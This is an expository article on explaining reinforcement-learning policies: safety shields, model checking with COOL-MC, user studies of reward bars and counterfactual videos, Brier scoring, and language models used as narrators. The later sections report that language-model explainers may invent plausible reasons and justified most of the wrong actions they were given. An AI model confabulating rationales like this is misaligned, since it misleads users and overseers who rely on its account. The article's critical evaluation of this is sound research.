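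Even when a policy chooses actions at random, a list of allowed actions can definitively explain why it didn't take a particular one. A shield is a program that blocks any action whose risk exceeds a set limit and lets the agent choose among the rest. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains a shield with a series of small trees, because a single tree for all the allowed actions would be too large. In the paper's example, a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle. The first tree classes the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that only braking is safe below 5 metres. The third shows that if the vehicle kept its speed, it would hit the obstacle within two more steps, even if it braked afterwards. The shield therefore blocks keeping speed, so the agent never does it, even if it chooses randomly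 among the remaining actions.

### Checking every reachable state

Model checking can show what a policy will eventually do without replacing the policy. It needs a complete model of the environment, which it uses to calculate the exact probability of an event. COOL-MC, a tool for checking trained policies, begins at the starting state, gets the policy's action, adds every state that action could lead to, and repeats this for each new state.

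For a stochastic policy, the tool has to add the states that may follow every action with a probability above zero. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, weight each of them by the probability of the action:

$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

In one example, the agent goes up with probability 0.3, and going up leads to position B with probability 0.2, which adds 0.06 to the chance of moving to B. The total chance is the sum of these products over all actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so only one term remains. The greedy courier therefore has a 10% chance of slipping on a dry day, while the Boltzmann courier has a 7.3% chance.

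An earlier version of COOL-MC checked stochastic policies as if they always took their likeliest action. In Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall while objects fall, Gross and Spieker show that this shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 when the policy's true probability was 1. The check allowed any number of steps in the game, so unlikely moves had unlimited chances to cause a collision. The correct check covered 40,960 states instead of 8,192 and took 22 minutes instead of two and a half. In two other games the shortcut gave the right probability, but only the full check could confirm that.

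In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a policy for maintaining three bridges over 20 years. The probability that at least one bridge fails is 3.55% under this policy and zero under the best possible policy. The model of this policy needed 27,856 states, compared with 156,579 for a model of all possible policies. Gross then repeated the check with altered observations. Rounding the first bridge's condition to three levels made almost no difference, but making the observations always indicate the last four years raised the probability of failure to 7.5%. These figures describe the policy when it takes a single action in each state. They don't measure the risk to real bridges, because Gross invented the rates of decay.

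A companion paper with the same short title, also by Gross (2026), checks a policy that orders blood platelets and finds that it never chooses several of the possible order sizes. A checker can establish this exactly for a deterministic policy. A Boltzmann policy gives every available action some probability, so a checker could at most report that a given order size is very unlikely.

| User's question | Greedy courier | Boltzmann courier, temperature 1 |
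|---|---|---|
| What will it do at a 10% risk? | Take the short route | Take the short route with probability 73% |
| Where does its action change? | Between 15% and 16% | The probability changes at every reading |
| What is the smallest change that would alter it? | A rise of six points | Depends on a chosen probability, or on the logged draw |
| Why not the long route? | It is worth less | It had a 27% chance and may come up tomorrow |
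| Does it ever take the long route at a 10% risk? | Never | On about one day in four |
| How likely is a slip? | 10% | 7.3%, from the draw and the floor together |

### What stays uncertain without the draw

A deterministic controller's actions can still have random outcomes. The greedy courier slips on one trip in ten, however well an explainer describes its policy. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), a policy that always gives the same treatment in the same state achieves the highest possible survival probability in a simulation, which is only 87.5%. A particular simulated patient's death may therefore not be due to any fault in the policy.

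A definite answer can still be wrong. The courier that valued the untried loading yard at 9 would cross it every day. STACHE could map the region in which it does so, and a one-question tree could reproduce its behaviour perfectly, but neither would reveal that no evidence supported the 9. A model checker could reveal the danger, but only if its model of the yard was accurate.

Determinism can also make a trivial difference look decisive. With a finer sensor, the short route is worth 5.02 at a risk of 14.9% and 4.98 at 15.1%. The greedy courier switches from always taking it to never taking it, while the Boltzmann courier's probability of taking it falls from 50.5% to 49.5%. "The risk rose by 0.2 points" is a true and complete explanation of the greedy courier's switch, but a user could easily conclude that the new route is much safer or better. A small error in the sensor or the value estimate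 could have caused the same switch. If the display also showed the 0.02 gap between the routes' values, the user could see that either choice was about as good.

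## Do these explanations help people understand the agent?

Showing the 0.02 gap between the routes' values helps only if people interpret it correctly, and researchers seldom check. In a survey of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, Saulières found that only 55 included a user study of their method, and the same number included a comparison with another method's explanations. The survey covers papers up to 2024, so these proportions may have changed.

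Studies with human participants mostly measure how well people predict the agent's next action, how well they judge its priorities, or how much they trust the explanation and how satisfied they are with it. An explanation can improve one of these measures without improving the others.

### Describing an agent and predicting its next action

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 participants with no background in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did. One group saw reward bars, which break down each action's value by type of reward. A second group saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

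At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen both explanations scored higher than the control group (F = 8.37, p = 0.005). If the two groups were the same size, the difference is about 0.74 standard deviations. Overall, people who saw reward bars scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012). People who saw saliency maps scored about 0.31 higher than people who didn't (p = 0.086), which is weak evidence of an effect.

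The reward bars also revealed a flaw in the agent's values. The values predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units, although the trained agent seemed never to attack one unless it had no other option. This happened because the Sarsa values still included the harm done by exploratory moves the agent no longer made. Only eight participants noticed the flaw, all of whom had seen the reward bars, and they were roughly one in eight of the people who had.

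The results for predicting the next action were much less clear. No group improved with practice, and which group did best depended on the situation. At four decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing.

At three decision points, people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. At one of them, a member of the control group correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to take every bar and map into account. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

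Participants had to predict each decision before seeing its explanation, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier ones. This test is demanding but fair if users are supposed to anticipate what an agent will do in new situations.

*RACCER* (2023) reports more successful predictions. Its method shows people situations in which the agent would have chosen a different action. Each of the study's 153 participants saw situations generated by one of two methods, and those who saw the ones from RACCER predicted the agent's actions with 76% accuracy. Both groups saw explanations, so this figure doesn't show how well people would have predicted the actions without any.

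### Judging what an agent is trying to achieve

An agent's next action may reveal little about its aims. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues trained agents with different priorities and instead asked participants to judge which of two rewards an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. They tested 127 people on a driving simulation and 159 on Pac-Man.

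Some participants saw reward bars and others saw short videos. The researchers also varied the situations shown. Some participants saw situations sampled at random from the agent's behaviour, while others saw situations picked by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that looks for states where the choice of action greatly affects the value.

Reward bars improved people's judgements in both tasks (p below 0.02 for driving and below 0.001 for Pac-Man), while HIGHLIGHTS improved them only in Pac-Man. Using both was not significantly better overall than reward bars alone, but it may have helped with close comparisons. For example, one driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw both explanations judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for reward bars alone, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% for neither, though the confidence intervals for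 these figures are wide.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suits reward bars unusually well. People can often answer "does the agent give priority to speed or to changing lanes?" by comparing the heights of two labelled bars, even if they can't predict what the car will do next.

The bars also came from the hybrid reward architecture, so they can include rewards the agent will never collect, even though they add up to the total it uses to choose actions. A person could therefore learn the agent's priorities correctly and still be wrong about which rewards it will collect.

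Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, showed people what would have followed from a different action. In their driving videos, a red rectangle marks where the car would have gone if it had taken its second-best action and then followed its usual policy, for seven steps in all. The researchers tested these videos on 115 people, each of whom saw one type of explanation:

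| What people saw | Correct judgements of priorities |
|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's behaviour only | 31% |
| Videos of the alternative outcome | 42% |
| Reward bars | 45% |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% |

The reported test statistics imply that, counting ties as half, a randomly chosen person who saw both the videos and the reward bars would outscore one who saw only the reward bars about 76% of the time, and one who saw only the videos 81% of the time. A second study, in which 49 people saw all three explanations, gave almost the same percentages. They always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but this can't explain the result of the first study.

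The combination probably works because the bars show which rewards the agent expects and the videos show how it would get them. But a video shows only one possible future, so someone watching the courier's short route would also need the damage bar to see the risk of a slip.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 100 people a harder task. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a situation from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and had to say which of the four goals that agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

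| Explanation | Correct goals | Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers for each explanation, neither of the last two results is clearly different from guessing. The chart of expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, because that was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, people were right about 30% of the time.

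The video was the only explanation that helped with every goal. The study had no comparison group that watched an ordinary recording of the agent playing, so the video may have helped simply by showing more of the agent's behaviour.

### Satisfaction, confidence and trust

People's ratings did not reliably reflect how much they had understood. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, they felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they identified far fewer goals from the description. They rated the chart of expected rewards lowest, although their answers with it were the second most accurate. When people were "very confident" in an answer based on the next action, they were right only 21% of the time.

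In the first study by Amitai and colleagues, the group that saw only the summary had the lowest accuracy and the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, though the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant. In their second study, participants judged the agents most accurately with the combination, but 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked the videos first. One participant called the combination too confusing. An engineer checking a controller may find it worth the extra effort, but a customer who wants to know why a parcel is late may not read it.

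Asking people whether they trust an agent is less useful without knowing whether the agent deserves that trust. Huang and colleagues' driving experiment had a better measure. It recorded whether people chose to take control from the policy that crashed more often, which showed whether their trust was justified, not just how strong it was.

### Testing people on a stochastic policy

The agents in the studies by Anderson, Septon, Amitai, Towers and their colleagues all learned Q-values and normally took the action with the highest one. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) came closer to testing people on a stochastic policy. It studied teams of robots, each with its own stochastic policy. The robots see only their immediate surroundings and have no shared clock, so the order in which they finish their tasks can vary from run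 to run.

Their explanations separate what must happen from what may happen. For example, task A must be complete before robots 2 and 4 can do task C, and task B may also need to be. In a study, 21 people made many more correct predictions with these explanations than with a baseline that listed only definite conditions. The effect sizes were 2.16 for questions about when robots do a task, 2.96 for why they don't, and 2.69 for what they do next. Participants also rated these explanations higher on all seven scales, including trust, so ratings and accuracy sometimes agree.

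These effects are very large, partly because the baseline left out information that people needed to answer questions about uncertain events. They are also based on differences between each person's two scores, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.74 from the strategy game.

A separate study with 20 people tested summaries that showed the robots' three most frequent plans from 100 runs and how often each occurred. People answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 for the baseline (an effect size of 0.96). Some questions asked which robots were most likely to complete a task, but none of the question types required a probability, so a person could do well without knowing whether "most likely" meant 51% or 99%. Similarly, "the courier may take the long route" is true both on dry days, when the chance is 27%, and on icy days, when it is 95%.

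Asking people to predict the next action wouldn't solve this problem, because someone who understands the policy better can score lower. Someone who wrongly believes that the Boltzmann courier always takes the short route on dry days would be right 73% of the time. Someone who knows the true probabilities would also be right 73% of the time if they always predicted the short route, but only 61% of the time if they imitated the courier by predicting "long" on a random 27% of days.

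Researchers should ask for a probability instead. If a person gives the short route a probability of $q$, the answer can be scored by its squared distance from what happened, with $o = 1$ for a short trip and $o = 0$ for a long one. This is called the Brier score, and lower is better. If the true probability is $p$, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big((q-o)^2\big) = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term comes from the randomness of the draw, and no answer can reduce it. The other term is zero only when $q = p$, so people do best by giving the probability they believe. On a dry day, an answer of 73% scores 0.20 on average, and an answer of 50%, which expresses no opinion, scores 0.25. An answer of 100% scores 0.27, which is worse than 50% even though it favours the more likely outcome.

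Researchers who can read the policy's probabilities can calculate $(q-p)^2$ directly, which removes luck from the score. If they relied on draws instead, they would need about 44 before the expected difference in Brier score between the answers of 73% and 100% reached twice its standard error.

The test should include different situations. The next table compares four people's beliefs about the courier, assuming half the days are icy. Each person predicts the route they think is more likely, or guesses if they think both are equally likely.

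| Believed chance of the short route | Trips predicted correctly | Average $(q-p)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 73% when dry, 5% when icy | 84% | 0 |
| 100% when dry, 0% when icy | 84% | 0.04 |
| 39% every day | 61% | 0.12 |
| 50% every day | 50% | 0.13 |

The person who answers 39% knows exactly how often the robot takes the short route overall, but doesn't know that the floor affects its choice. The squared error reflects that gap. It also differs between the first two people, even though they make identical predictions of the next action.

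If the explanation displays "73%", participants can copy it. A better question asks about a situation they haven't seen, such as a 5% risk of slipping, for which the correct answer is 88%. To get close to 88%, participants need some understanding of how the risk affects the action's value and how that value affects the action's probability.

### Language models as narrators

Several recent systems use a language model to turn the output of explanation methods into ordinary sentences. *TalkToAgent* does this with five copies of a language model, each with its own role. One copy, the coordinator, chooses an explanation tool based on the user's question. The tool might calculate which inputs influenced an action, predict future rewards, or simulate an alternative. Another copy, the explainer, then writes an answer based on the results.

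The other three copies help with alternatives that require new code. If a user asks why the agent isn't replaced by a simple on-off controller, one copy writes that controller, a second checks that it does what the user asked, and a third suggests corrections when something goes wrong. The system can also turn a vague request, such as one for more conservative behaviour, into a number. A value of 0.3, for example, means that each action moves only 30% of the way from the previous action to the one the agent originally chose.

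The researchers tested *TalkToAgent* on an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. With GPT-4.1, the coordinator matched 90 sample questions to the right type of explanation 97.5% of the time when its instructions included examples, and 96.6% of the time when they didn't. The smallest model they tried scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. These figures measure whether the system picks the right tool, not whether its final answer is correct. The researchers judged the written explanations only by discussing examples of them, and didn't test them on users.

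Calling a tool first gives the narrator real numbers to work from, but the narrator may still draw conclusions that the numbers don't support. If a customer asks why the courier took the long route on Tuesday, the narrator would need the action probabilities and the record of which action was sampled, as well as the reward differences. With only the reward differences, it might invent a reason.

### What a narrator knows about the environment

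*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests whether language models know the facts that such explanations depend on. It uses seven small environments, including a slippery grid, a river-crossing puzzle, a stock-trading task and a dam. A model checker calculated the exact answers, so grading the language models required no human judges or other language model.

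The questions included which action is best or worst in a state, how likely the agent is to reach its goal, and which of two states is safer. The test used up to 20 cases of each type, favouring ones likely to be difficult, such as two states with almost the same value.

| Answers from | Average score, difficult cases |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% |
| Random answers | 51% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% |

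Qwen3.5's average combines very different scores. It scored 99% on the river-crossing puzzle and 98% on a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, but only 59% on a scheduling task, where random answers scored 53%. Both puzzles are famous, so the model may have reproduced solutions from its training data. An explainer that does well on a textbook problem may therefore be much less reliable on a company's own robot.

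The result for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, is less certain than it looks. On randomly selected cases it scored 55%, about the same as random answers. On the difficult cases, its low average depends heavily on two types of question, one asking which of two states is safer and the other asking which is more promising. In four environments, every score on these questions was exactly 0 or 1, which suggests that there were very few of them. If we leave out these questions in those environments, the small model averages 50% and random answers average 47%. The two larger models' lead over random answers is more certain.

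These percentages are also not strictly pass rates, because the scoring probably gave credit for answers that were close. According to the paper, a probability is correct only if it equals the exact value, but random answers to these questions scored between 45% and 75% on the difficult cases, which would be almost impossible under exact matching.

According to Gross and Spieker, a model can give faithful explanations only if it passes their test. A model that can't identify dangerous states can't be relied on to explain why an agent avoided one. This applies best to a model that works without tools. A system like *TalkToAgent* could report a danger correctly if a tool calculated it first, even if the model couldn't have identified it alone.

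Passing the test is also not enough to show an understanding of the agent, because the questions are about the best possible behaviour in the environment, and the agent may behave differently or have wrong estimates. For example, a language model could correctly give the value of the courier's short route as 6 but fail to predict that the robot estimates it at 6.8.

### When a plausible reason is not an explanation

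*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a related argument about language models that account for human decisions. It distinguishes predicting what someone will choose, writing a plausible rationale for the choice, and explaining the choice by identifying what produced it. A model that does the first two hasn't necessarily done the third, because it could predict the choice from general patterns and then add a convincing story.

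The argument also applies to language models that describe other agents, where the problem may be just as serious. In the test described earlier, language models justified most of the wrong actions they were asked to explain. Most of the studies with human participants above would not detect this, because a false explanation can still help people predict an agent's actions or make them more satisfied.

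Wang recommends that researchers first state exactly what they want to explain, such as a preference, a rule or the use of some information, and then check whether a system that invents reasons could also pass their test. One way to check is to withhold or swap the outcome and see how the explanation changes.

A researcher could easily run this check on the courier robot by giving a language model the same values, temperature and floor conditions twice, saying once that the robot took the short route and once that it took the long one. The model might explain the short route as a way to save time and the long route as a way to avoid a slip. Both explanations would sound sensible, even though the trips differed only in the random number used to sample the route.
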